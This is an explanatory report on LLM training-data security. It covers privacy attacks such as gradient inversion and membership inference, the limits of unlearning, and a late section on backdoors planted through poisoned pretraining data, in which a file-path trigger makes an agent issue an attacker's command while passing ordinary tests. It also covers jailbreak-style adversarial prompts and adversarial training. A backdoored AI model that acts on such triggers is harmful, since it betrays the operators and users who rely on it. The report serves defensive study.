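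Attackers can also use poisoning to steal data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who plants training data that makes a model memorise other people's records, which the attacker has never seen. DP-SGD stopped the model from generating those records directly, but an indirect version of the attack still recovered them at privacy settings that left the model usable. If the developer applied DP-SGD correctly, the attack must have succeeded within the mathematical limit, which holds even when an attacker has chosen the rest of the data. Perhaps epsilon was large, or the records were easy to guess or appeared more than once. A company that reports only that it used differential privacy therefore tells its customers very little. They also need to know the epsilon, the delta, the privacy unit and how often their details appear in the data.

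## Does limiting access or keeping data apart protect it?

Access controls protect training data from people who shouldn't see the files, but they don't limit what permitted users can learn about that data by querying the trained model. Keeping each organisation's data on its own machines also protects it less than it seems to, because attackers can often rebuild the text from the numbers those machines exchange.

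### What access control and encryption protect

Access control determines who can open, copy or change a file. Encryption makes a stolen file unreadable without the key. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. Encryption during processing is the hardest, because ordinary software has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. A secure enclave decrypts data inside a sealed-off part of the computer, where even the computer's administrator can't read it.

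| Measure | Whom it stops at the company with the customer assistant | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | An employee without permission to open the email archive | An employee with permission, or someone who steals that employee's login |
| Encrypted storage | A thief who copies the disk | A thief who also gets the key |
| Secure enclave | Staff of a cloud provider who try to read the emails during fine-tuning | A customer whose poisoned email the company loads into the enclave itself |

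A model fine-tuned inside an enclave memorises as much as it would outside, because the training is the same.

The company can get more from access control by also applying it to the model. It could train one model on medical complaints and let only the staff who handle those complaints use it. Any complaint the model leaked would then go to people who could have read the original. This would satisfy the agencies' rule that a model's output should have the same classification as its input data.

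### Hiding probabilities and limiting queries

Developers usually offer a commercial LLM through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which an attacker can use to calculate the loss that many membership inference attacks need. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that the APIs for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned no probabilities, while those for GPT-4 and Gemini returned the top 20.

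Attackers can estimate token probabilities that an API doesn't return. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model the start of a passage, had it generate one token, and measured how close that token was in meaning to the real one, repeating this along the passage. They then used an open model, whose probabilities are available, to convert the similarities into an estimated loss. On Pythia 6.9B, their attack had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.50 to 0.66 for five attacks that used real probabilities. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 4.9% of members, compared with 8.8% for the best of the five.

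The benchmark in that comparison, WikiMIA, takes its members and non-members from different periods, so all of the attacks may have relied partly on how recent the text was. Hiding probabilities gave little protection on this benchmark, but the results are poor evidence that any of the attacks can detect membership reliably.

Attackers can extract text without seeing the model's probabilities, because the output itself contains the protected text. But extraction may take many attempts, so Liu and colleagues propose measuring protection by the number of queries needed. A model reaches level *b* if any attacker would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain a protected passage. If the best attack needs 10,000 queries on average, the model reaches level 13 (8,192 queries) but not level 14 (16,384).

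Differential privacy limits only how much one record can raise the probability that a model generates a passage, so a famous paragraph that appears in many records could still be easy to extract. Liu and colleagues limit the probability itself, which is more useful to a publisher worried about copying.

The value of a query limit depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

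1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 100 queries a day, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding on the first day. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 95% over a month, so the company has to recognise accounts that belong to the same person. No workable limit protects a phone number that the assistant reveals on the first attempt.

Rate limits mostly slow researchers down. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes tests for memorised text that needed up to 3,200 calls per dataset on commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the software reached a rate limit, it waited and tried again. Cost can be a bigger obstacle, and Ahmed and colleagues tested fewer books than they might have because of it. But *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) puts the cost of a test that measures the probabilities of 64 million tokens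 at only $179.20, based on May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Query limits are thus a better defence against someone who wants to copy a whole dataset than against someone who wants one customer's details.

### Federated learning and gradient inversion

Suppose the company and seven similar firms want to train a shared assistant, but none of them will hand over its emails. With federated learning, each firm trains the current model on its own emails and sends only an update to a server, which averages the updates and starts another round. In the simplest version, the update is the gradient.

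The emails stay where they are, but the gradient contains information about them. Many layers of an LLM multiply a table of numbers Z, with one row for each token of the text, by a table of parameters W to produce an output Q. The gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ × ∂L/∂Q

where L is the loss. The gradient is therefore a mixture of the rows that represent the text. A server that knows the model can look for tokens whose rows fit the mixture, or it can start with made-up text and adjust it until its gradient matches the one the firm sent. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

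*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025, first presented in 2024) describes an attack on BERT, an older model, used here to classify sentences. Earlier attacks had often assumed convenient conditions, such as training without dropout, which disables random parts of a model. With dropout on, the new attack recovered about 88% of the words from an update covering one short sentence. From an update covering 32 sentences, without their labels or individual lengths, it recovered 54% of the words but only 31% of the adjacent word pairs.

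Gradient inversion also works on Gemma 3 4B, a newer model that generates text. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacked it by adjusting the numerical representations of the tokens until they fitted the gradient. The table shows the share of words recovered from 16-token texts when the participant added random noise to each number in the gradient.

| Texts per update | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
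|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 27.8% | 19.4% |

An earlier attack recovered nothing once any noise was added, so a test with that attack alone would have made noise look like a complete defence. The new results, however, may be too pessimistic about noise. Fine-tuning with noise hardly affected the model's accuracy on a set of questions until the noise exceeded 0.01, but Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack only up to 0.001. Participants might be able to add ten times that much noise with little loss of accuracy, and the experiment did not measure how much text would then leak.

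BERT tolerated noise less well. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), its performance fell from 0.77 to 0.25 at the highest noise level Feng and colleagues tried. Even then, epsilon was above two million, which is no guarantee of privacy. They also tried pruning, in which the participant sends only the largest values in the gradient. Discarding 99% of the values cut the performance score to 0.45, yet one version of the attack still recovered 67% of the words.

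In these attacks, the server follows the rules and only analyzes what it receives. A server that breaks the rules can do more, because it usually supplies the model that everyone starts from. *MineGrad* (2026) describes a server that alters this model so that participants' updates reveal their data, even when they train only a small add-on. Participants could detect an altered copy of a public model by comparing its hash with the developer's.

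The other participants are a risk too, since they all receive the shared model. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, simulated four participants who fine-tuned Llama models on a public archive of company emails, using each email only once. The researchers gave the shared model the first 80% of an email and asked for the rest. In the last ten of 60 rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 1.5% of the emails almost perfectly, up from 0.4% in the first ten. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 2.0%. A participant who compared successive versions of the model could recover more.

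Guo and colleagues then checked the best 30% of the completions by hand. The 8-billion-parameter model correctly supplied 44 of 118 names, dates and contact details, compared with 14 of 84 after three rounds. Some were probably easy to guess from the text it was given. Training only a small add-on kept leakage low in the two smallest models, but those models learned little from the emails. Adding noise or penalising large changes to the model involved a similar trade-off.

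### Why secure aggregation makes poison harder to find

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of the updates without seeing any one of them. Suppose that three firms' updates are the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 20 for the first and second firms, 9 for the first and third, and 5 for the second and third, the firms send

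- 4 + 20 + 9 = 33
- 7 − 20 + 5 = −8
- 1 − 9 − 5 = −13

The total is 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1, because the random numbers cancel out. A real update contains millions or billions of numbers, and the firms hide each one this way.

The total can still leak text. Feng and colleagues found that their attack worked about as well on the average of several participants' updates as on one participant's update covering the same number of texts. If eight firms each contribute four short sentences, the total covers 32 sentences, the case in which the attack on BERT recovered 54% of the words. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack designed for gradients that combine several texts. Secure aggregation still hides which firm a recovered sentence came from, unless the sentence itself reveals it, and it should protect better as more firms take part.

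However, secure aggregation blocks defences that detect poison by looking for an update unlike the others, because the server can't inspect the updates separately. If the third firm sends an update of 100 instead of 1, a server that receives individual updates can reject it as far too large. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total of 111 and can't identify which firm sent the bad update. A subtler attacker would keep the total within its usual range.

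Some designs hide individual updates from the server but still allow some checks for poisoning. The server could divide 80 participants into ten groups, aggregate each group securely and compare the ten totals. Smaller groups make a poisoner easier to find but hide each member's data less well. Participants could also attach a cryptographic proof that their update is below a maximum size, which would stop the update of 100 but not a small poisoned one. Or an enclave could inspect each update and release only the total, if the participants trust the enclave and its inspection software.

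### Splitting a model between machines

In split inference, a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the results, called activations, to a server that runs the remaining layers. The user's text, such as a customer's question to the assistant, never leaves the device, but this arrangement still puts it at risk. Split inference does not expose the model's training data. Split training does, because the activations are then computed from training text.

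*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) measured how much text an eavesdropper could rebuild from the activations of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. The paper's simplest attack learns from public text how to convert activations back into tokens. The table compares this attack with always guessing the most common token.

| Text | Tokens recovered | Tokens guessed correctly without an attack |
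|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 63.25% | 2.64% |
| Computer code | 64.94% | 20.31% |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 100% | 6.25% |

The perfect score is for invented notes that follow a fixed template, so real medical records would probably be harder to recover. But a better attack recovered much more of ordinary text. For each position, it listed 32 likely tokens, ran them through a public copy of the model's first layers and kept those whose activations matched. It recovered 94.2% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages.

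During split training, the server also sends gradients back to the device, and an eavesdropper who used both signals recovered 97.4% of the tokens. The share of 32-token passages recovered without error rose far more, from 13.7% to 37.8%, because all 32 tokens have to be right. If errors were independent, the expected shares would be about 15% and 43%.

Larger models are no safer. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) recovered roughly 85% to 97% of tokens from undefended versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Keeping more layers on the device barely helped. For medical text on Llama 2 7B, they recovered 85% of tokens when the device ran the first four of the model's 32 layers and 81% when it ran the first 16.

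The paper's own defence adds small modules called adapters that compress the activations into fewer numbers, which discards some information about the text. The table gives the share of tokens recovered from Llama 2 7B, with the model's perplexity in brackets (lower is better).

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% (33) | 85% (17) | 95% (10) |
| Light noise | 76% (46) | 69% (21) | 89% (12) |
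| Heavy noise | 17% (2,537) | 27% (4,222) | 56% (903) |
| Adapters | 63% (90) | 54% (60) | 54% (12) |

Heavy noise protects the text but badly degrades the model. The adapters are a better compromise, especially for legal text, and slow the system by only 6% to 8%. They also hide rare words, such as drug names, better than common ones. However, an attacker still recovers more than half of the tokens. The adapter figures here come from an attacker trained afresh against the defence. In their own comparison, Noorbakhsh and colleagues list about 51% for all three kinds of text, which matches the results for the attacker used to train the adapters.

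Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each activation with one from an earlier text. The attacker then recovered at most 1.5% of passages in full, but still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and about half to two-thirds of the names. The defence raised the model's perplexity by 27% to 32%.

The agencies recommend secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute a result together without seeing each other's data. It would hide the activations completely, but it is slow. Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite cryptographic systems that take 14 minutes per token on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so a 300-token reply would take almost three days.

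### When contributors can also query the model

Some developers fine-tune models on conversations that users submit. A user can poison this dataset and then query the finished model to extract other users' data, even though each user sees only their own contributions. In experiments from *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the attacker's contributions trained the model, when asked for a question on some topic, to repeat one from its training data. The model also repeated questions that other people had contributed. The attacker saw only the model's text and didn't need to know which model the developer had started from.

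The researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones and counted how many of the other contributors' questions the model reproduced almost word for word. For Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on maths questions, the share rose from 2.4% without poison to 8.4% with it. The effect varied widely. For Qwen2.5-7B on a second dataset, the share rose only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Raising the number of queries above the standard budget increased the share of maths questions recovered from Qwen2.5-7B from 6.5% to 19.3%.

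The attack was weaker when users could write only the prompts and the developer's own chatbot wrote the answers. The figure for Qwen2.5-14B on the maths questions was then 3.5%. A company that trains on chats with its own assistant is in this position, so it is less exposed than one that accepts finished question-and-answer pairs. The experiments used maths and coding questions, so the results don't directly measure how many personal details would leak.

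Filters offered little help. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision (here, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best filter, which looked for unusual answers, caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall), and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision). Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.378. An LLM judge scored 0.024. At the best filter's recall, about 61 of every 100 poisoned examples would remain. In a separate run with only 50 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-14B revealed 3.7 times as many questions as it did without poison.

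Training the models to predict only the answers, and not the questions before them, worked somewhat better than filtering. It reduced the number of questions that leaked almost word for word, but poisoning still increased the leakage in most of the settings the researchers tried.

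## Can poisoned or personal data be removed after training?

The only sure way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain from a version that was never trained on that data. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own emails can usually afford this, but the developer who pretrained the model rarely can. Methods that adjust the existing model cost less, but in tests they have often failed to remove poison, or have hidden private text without erasing it.

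### Why deleting a file leaves the model unchanged

Training on each email slightly changes many of the same parameters. As *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) explains, the details of individual examples and the general patterns merge into a single set of parameters. No part of the model stores only one customer's complaint. If the company with the customer assistant deletes the complaint from its archive, the parameters don't change, and the assistant answers exactly as before.

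*Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) describes five levels of deletion for software that processes documents. At the first level, the operator deletes the file. At the second, the operator deletes the numerical representations that search software made from it. The fourth level is removing facts from a model's parameters. Current systems work almost entirely at the first two levels, which is enough if an assistant only looks up a company's emails in a database, but not if the company fine-tuned the model on them.

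The ideal is exact unlearning, which produces a model that could just as well have come from training without the data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it by comparing probabilities. If A is the training method, D the full dataset and F the part to forget, an unlearning method U is exact when, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S]

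Like differential privacy, the definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. Differential privacy is not a substitute for removing data after training, because it doesn't delete a particular record on request.

Developers have four main options, listed here roughly from the most certain and expensive to the least.

| Option | What the developer redoes | Records it needs | Assurance |
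|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All training since the data came in | The remaining data and a list of the examples to leave out | Complete for the listed examples |
| Separable training | Only the part of the model that used the data | The same, plus which part used each example | Complete for the listed examples |
| Approximate unlearning | A short extra training run | The text to forget, and often a sample of the rest | Usually only what tests can show |
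| Further training on clean data | An extra training run of any length | Clean data | Only what tests can show |

Full retraining and separable training both depend on provenance records. To leave out one customer's emails, the company has to know which training examples came from those emails, including examples it redacted, split or merged during preparation.

### Retraining without the data

Repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute, even for a modest model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used 512 high-end chips for three days to pretrain a model with 7 billion parameters. Later training takes much less. When Hu and colleagues built a 4-billion-parameter agent from scratch, everything after pretraining took about 6% as much chip time as pretraining.

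The company can therefore remove an email exactly by fine-tuning the downloaded model again without it. It repeats the fine-tuning every few months anyway, so waiting for the next round would add almost no work, but the old model would stay in use until then. This works only if each round starts from the downloaded model. If the company has built each version on the one before, it has to go back to the last version trained before the email was added and repeat every later round without it.

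Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if a developer retrains a model without identifying all the poisoned data, the poison that remains will put the backdoor into the new model too. Suppose a pretraining corpus contains 600 poisoned documents and the developer finds half. The remaining 300 are more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Provenance records can help, because a developer who traces one poisoned page to a website can drop everything from that site.

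*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that even after exact unlearning, the remaining data may reveal what the developer deleted. For example, if an employee forwarded a customer's complaint to a colleague, deleting the original leaves the customer's personal data in the forwarded copy.

### Training in separable parts

A developer who expects deletions can arrange the training so that each deletion affects only part of the model. The best-known scheme is SISA, from *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice. To delete a record from the fourth slice, the developer reloads the copy saved after the third and resumes training without that record. *An Introduction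 to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes how the training software saves the shard and slice number of every record for this purpose.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. Ten requests spread at random across ten shards will affect six or seven shards on average. In tests on small models with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, SISA handled eight requests on one dataset 4.63 times as efficiently as full retraining, and 18 requests on another 2.45 times as efficiently. The company could reduce retraining by keeping all of a customer's emails in one shard and putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted in the last slice. Using more shards also reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but each model then learns from less data, and accuracy fell in the 2019 tests.

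*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such schemes rarely practical for modern LLMs because they need special training software and much more storage. They are easier to apply to fine-tuning. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) leave the downloaded model unchanged and train small add-ons to its layers. The add-on for the top layer learns from slice 1, the next from slices 1 and 2, and so on down. If a customer wants an email in slice 3 deleted, the developer switches off every add-on that trained on slice 3, without retraining anything.

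A deletion from slice 1 would disable all the add-ons. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train several copies with the slices in different orders and use whichever copy keeps the most add-ons after a deletion. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. The method covers only the fine-tuning data.

Shi and colleagues extended the idea to much larger datasets. Their model, FlexOlmo, consists of modules and a router that chooses which modules process each token. They trained one module on public web text and froze it. Each data owner can then train another module alongside it, using only that owner's data. Removing a module removes everything it learned from its dataset. When they removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

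This separation reduced performance somewhat. With modules for maths, code and educational text, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional model trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 but needed about twice as much computation. A conventional model trained with the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore on half the data, averaged 46.3.

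However, deleting a module removes everything it learned from its owner's data. To remove one document and keep the rest, the module's owner would have to retrain it, which took 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the public model. The guarantee also doesn't cover text that appears in the public data. The public module is an ordinary model trained on web pages, so poison in those pages would be as hard to remove as it is from any other model.

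### Approximate unlearning and the tests it fails

Approximate unlearning tries to undo the effect of certain examples on a trained model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) explains that this can ruin the model's general performance. A later method, negative preference optimisation, is more stable because it treats the text as a rejected answer instead of pushing the loss as high as possible. Both methods need the text itself, so the company shouldn't delete an email from its archive until unlearning is finished.

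Unlearning performed poorly against data poisoning in an early set of tests. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on a small image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews. Each method was given a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method matched retraining against every attack, and success on one model did not reliably predict success on the other. For example, gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2.

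The usual check for leftover data would have missed many of these failures. Researchers often run a membership inference attack after unlearning and, if the attack fails, conclude that the data are gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test, in which they added a known pattern of random noise to some training examples and checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning. Most methods did well on a standard loss-based membership test, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the examples.

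The researchers suggest two reasons why poison persists. It seems to move the parameters further than the same number of clean examples would, and in directions that training on clean data barely affects. They checked both ideas only on simple linear models, so neither is established for LLMs. *MUBox* (2025), a later study of image classifiers, also found that success in removing known poison varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

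### Forgotten text that comes back

An LLM can pass a test of whether it has forgotten a text and still reveal that text later. One cause is quantization, which rounds a model's parameters to save memory. Unlearning often changes each parameter only slightly. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that if most of the changes are smaller than half the gap between rounded values, rounding can cancel the unlearning. For example, if the rounded values are 0.1 apart, a parameter that unlearning moves from 0.51 to 0.54 still rounds to 0.5. A company could test the full model, find that it no longer repeats the text, and then release a compressed version that does.

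Some newer unlearning methods are better at preventing forgotten knowledge from returning when a model's weights are rounded to fewer bits. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also describes its method as robust, but its results are mixed. After rounding to 4 bits, the score for repeating forgotten news articles word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for knowing their contents rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Both scores fell slightly for books. Developers should therefore test the exact version of the model they plan to release.

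Further fine-tuning can also bring text back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 2 on the material they were supposed to have forgotten. Models unlearned with any of three common methods recovered it rapidly. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining without the data. The comparison with retraining is necessary because any model learns text it trains on. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts recovery as evidence of leftover information only if it is consistently faster than in a reference model trained only on the retained data.

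Many tests check only the model's most likely answer, although chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. According to work cited in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), ordinary random sampling can retrieve most of the knowledge that LLMs have supposedly unlearned. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a user may also be able to infer a missing fact from related ones. If the assistant can no longer name a customer's illness but can still name her medicine and clinic, someone may still be able to infer the illness.

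### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean data appeals to developers who suspect poison but can't find it, because it needs no list of bad examples. It slowly weakened the simple language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried it on image classifiers poisoned to lower their accuracy. It raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining, but typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs.

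The October 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues are a harder test, because they followed a backdoor through all the usual stages of building an agent. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. That is roughly 500,000 documents. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages:

1. Fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples of terminal commands, general questions and safe answers.
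2. Preference training, which taught the model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones.
3. Reinforcement learning, in which software rewarded the model for commands that worked.

The researchers drew 32 samples for each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any sample contained the attacker's command. They argue that an agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. But this measure makes occasional behaviour look common. If each sample independently had a 5% chance of containing the command, the success rate would be about 81%.

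The table therefore also gives the rate for single samples. The trigger was a family of ordinary-looking file paths. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Parameters | After pretraining, any of 32 | After fine-tuning, any of 32 | After preference training, any of 32 | After reinforcement learning, any of 32 | After reinforcement learning, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
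| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. The researchers' explanation is that a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. After fine-tuning taught it that format, the association it had learned from the poison could affect its actions. The two later stages had little effect.

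The backdoor was less reliable under other conditions. Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% across the three runs. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's final success rate was 10.5% if at least one of 32 samples had to succeed, and 1.8% for a single sample.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The clean training stages were not designed to remove a backdoor and were tiny compared with pretraining, so longer or more targeted training might work better. But the attack grew stronger with model size, and developers have no good reason to expect routine fine-tuning to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus.

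### Finding the data to remove

When an agent does something it shouldn't, its developer can try to trace the behaviour back to the training data. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a given output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The developer ranks the examples by estimated influence and inspects those at the top. This requires somebody to notice the bad behaviour first, so the developer can't use it to find the data behind a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

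Tracing can work very well on small datasets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a search for 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000. RepT, a method that traces influence through the model's internal representations of text, found them with nearly 100% precision. Other gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. However, all the poisoned examples contained the same trigger word, and a pretraining corpus is vastly larger than this dataset.

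The results also depend on how the developer describes the behaviour. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that the best description varied with the kind of corruption and the tracing method. Some clean examples may also contain the trigger, and a good method must not flag them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence was only weakly related to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the examples. It is therefore worth retraining a small model without the suspected examples and measuring the attack success rate before paying for a full run.

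Personal data is usually easier to find by searching the archive for the customer's name and address than by tracing the model's output back to training records. But *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* notes that a removal request may not match any identifiable set of training records. A customer might ask the company to make its assistant forget a fact that the model pieced together from several emails or learned from unknown web pages during pretraining.

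Good records also let the company document how it removed data. *Traceprop* (2026) describes software that produces an erasure report containing the source file, the deleted rows, the processing steps, the unlearning method and a hash. The hash can help an auditor check whether anyone has altered the report, but not whether the unlearning worked. The sample report labels the unlearning as approximate and lists a rise in the model's loss on the deleted rows from 3.2 to 4.8.

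### Erasure requests and append-only logs

The records that make removal possible may also contain personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but an append-only log exposes any change to past entries. If a company deleted a customer's entry, an auditor couldn't easily tell lawful erasure from tampering.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addresses the hardest version of this conflict in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), finalised in July. A blockchain is an append-only log that many parties hold copies of, so no single party can erase an entry everywhere. According to heise online's *Right to erasure*, the draft's basic rule is to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. A company that keeps its own log has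 more control, but it can use the same designs.

The simplest design keeps personal data out of the log. K&L Gates' *New EDPB guidelines processing personal data on blockchain* (2025) lists storage outside the chain, hashing and encryption among the draft guidelines' recommendations. If the company logs only hashes of its emails, someone could still confirm a guess at a short email by hashing the guess. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each email's text before hashing it. It would store the number with the email, and erasing both would leave a hash that nobody could practically link to the text. *Mandato* (2026) uses hashes similarly, so that a log of AI agents' actions can be checked later without storing sensitive values in bulk.

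The company could also encrypt the log entries and destroy the key when a customer asks for erasure, which makes the entry unreadable but leaves the chain intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a problem with its own version, which derives each entry's key from a master key that covers a whole period. If the company destroys only the entry's key, anyone with the master key can derive that key again and read the entry. Destroying the master key would make every other entry from that period unreadable too, unless the company first protects those entries with new keys.

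*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) separates the plan of a training run from the data. The permanent plan lists only which numbered example went into each position. After the developer deletes an example's text, the software can replay the run without changing the plan by putting a dummy in that position and giving it a weight of zero.

None of these designs is certain to satisfy the law. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim that destroying a key meets the GDPR's requirements, since that depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps its records and whether the remaining details still point to a person. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final guidelines give no further guidance on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. An example's number in a training plan could still identify a customer if the company keeps a list matching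 numbers to names. The company needs that list to find the customer's emails and retrain without them, so it should erase her entry only after retraining.

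## Do training-data controls help against adversarial prompts?

Training-data controls do little against adversarial prompts, because these attacks begin after training. If a customer hides an instruction in an email to a company's AI assistant, the model may follow it even if none of its training data was poisoned. Data controls can still help if a developer trains the model to refuse adversarial prompts, leaves dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, or restricts which documents the model reads when it answers.

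In their governance review, Pahune and colleagues extend their untested claims about poisoning to adversarial attacks on finished models. The backdoor defences that Vassilev and colleagues survey come mostly from work on image classifiers. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) list adversarial instructions in ordinary language as an unresolved problem in their survey of web security, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They propose checking inputs, isolating outputs, limiting what agents can do and monitoring the system in use, none of which changes the training data.

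### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training starts with requests that the model should refuse. Software disguises each request in a way that might get past the model's restrictions, and the developer trains the model to refuse the disguised version too. One common method adjusts the model to lower

log P(harmful answer | disguised request) − log P(refusal | disguised request)

This makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. A second term penalises changes in how the model responds to ordinary requests, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

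Adversarial training was first developed for image classifiers. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone alters a few pixels, so a developer can train against small changes to each picture. A harmful request can take countless forms that look nothing alike, so good results on image classifiers are weak evidence about LLMs.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) compares several kinds of adversarial training on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the model's compliance score on XSTest, a test of needless refusals, where higher is better.

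| Training | Added strings | Random variations | Fluent generated prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| A mixture of attacks, including added strings | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Fluent generated prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
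| Fluent generated prompts plus internal changes | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

Training on a mixture that included strings added to prompts cut the success rate of such strings to 4%, but fluent prompts written by another model still worked 77% of the time. A model trained only on fluent prompts blocked most of them but failed against random variations of a request. Some protection carried over to unfamiliar attacks, since training only on changes inside the model stopped every random variation.

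The last row shows the researchers' own method, which has the best overall result. However, its training prompts came from the same generator as the strongest test attack, so the 36% may be too optimistic for a new kind of attack.

The choice of training prompts made a large difference. A model trained on 16 prompts per request that had worked well against the undefended model blocked 78% of fluent attacks. A model trained on 16 ineffective prompts per request blocked 39%, less than the 46% blocked by a model trained on one effective prompt per request.

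Other defences seem to generalise better. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that learns to strengthen or weaken selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. After training on undisguised harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence against added strings. This defence also cut the success rate of hand-written attacks from 38% to 4%.

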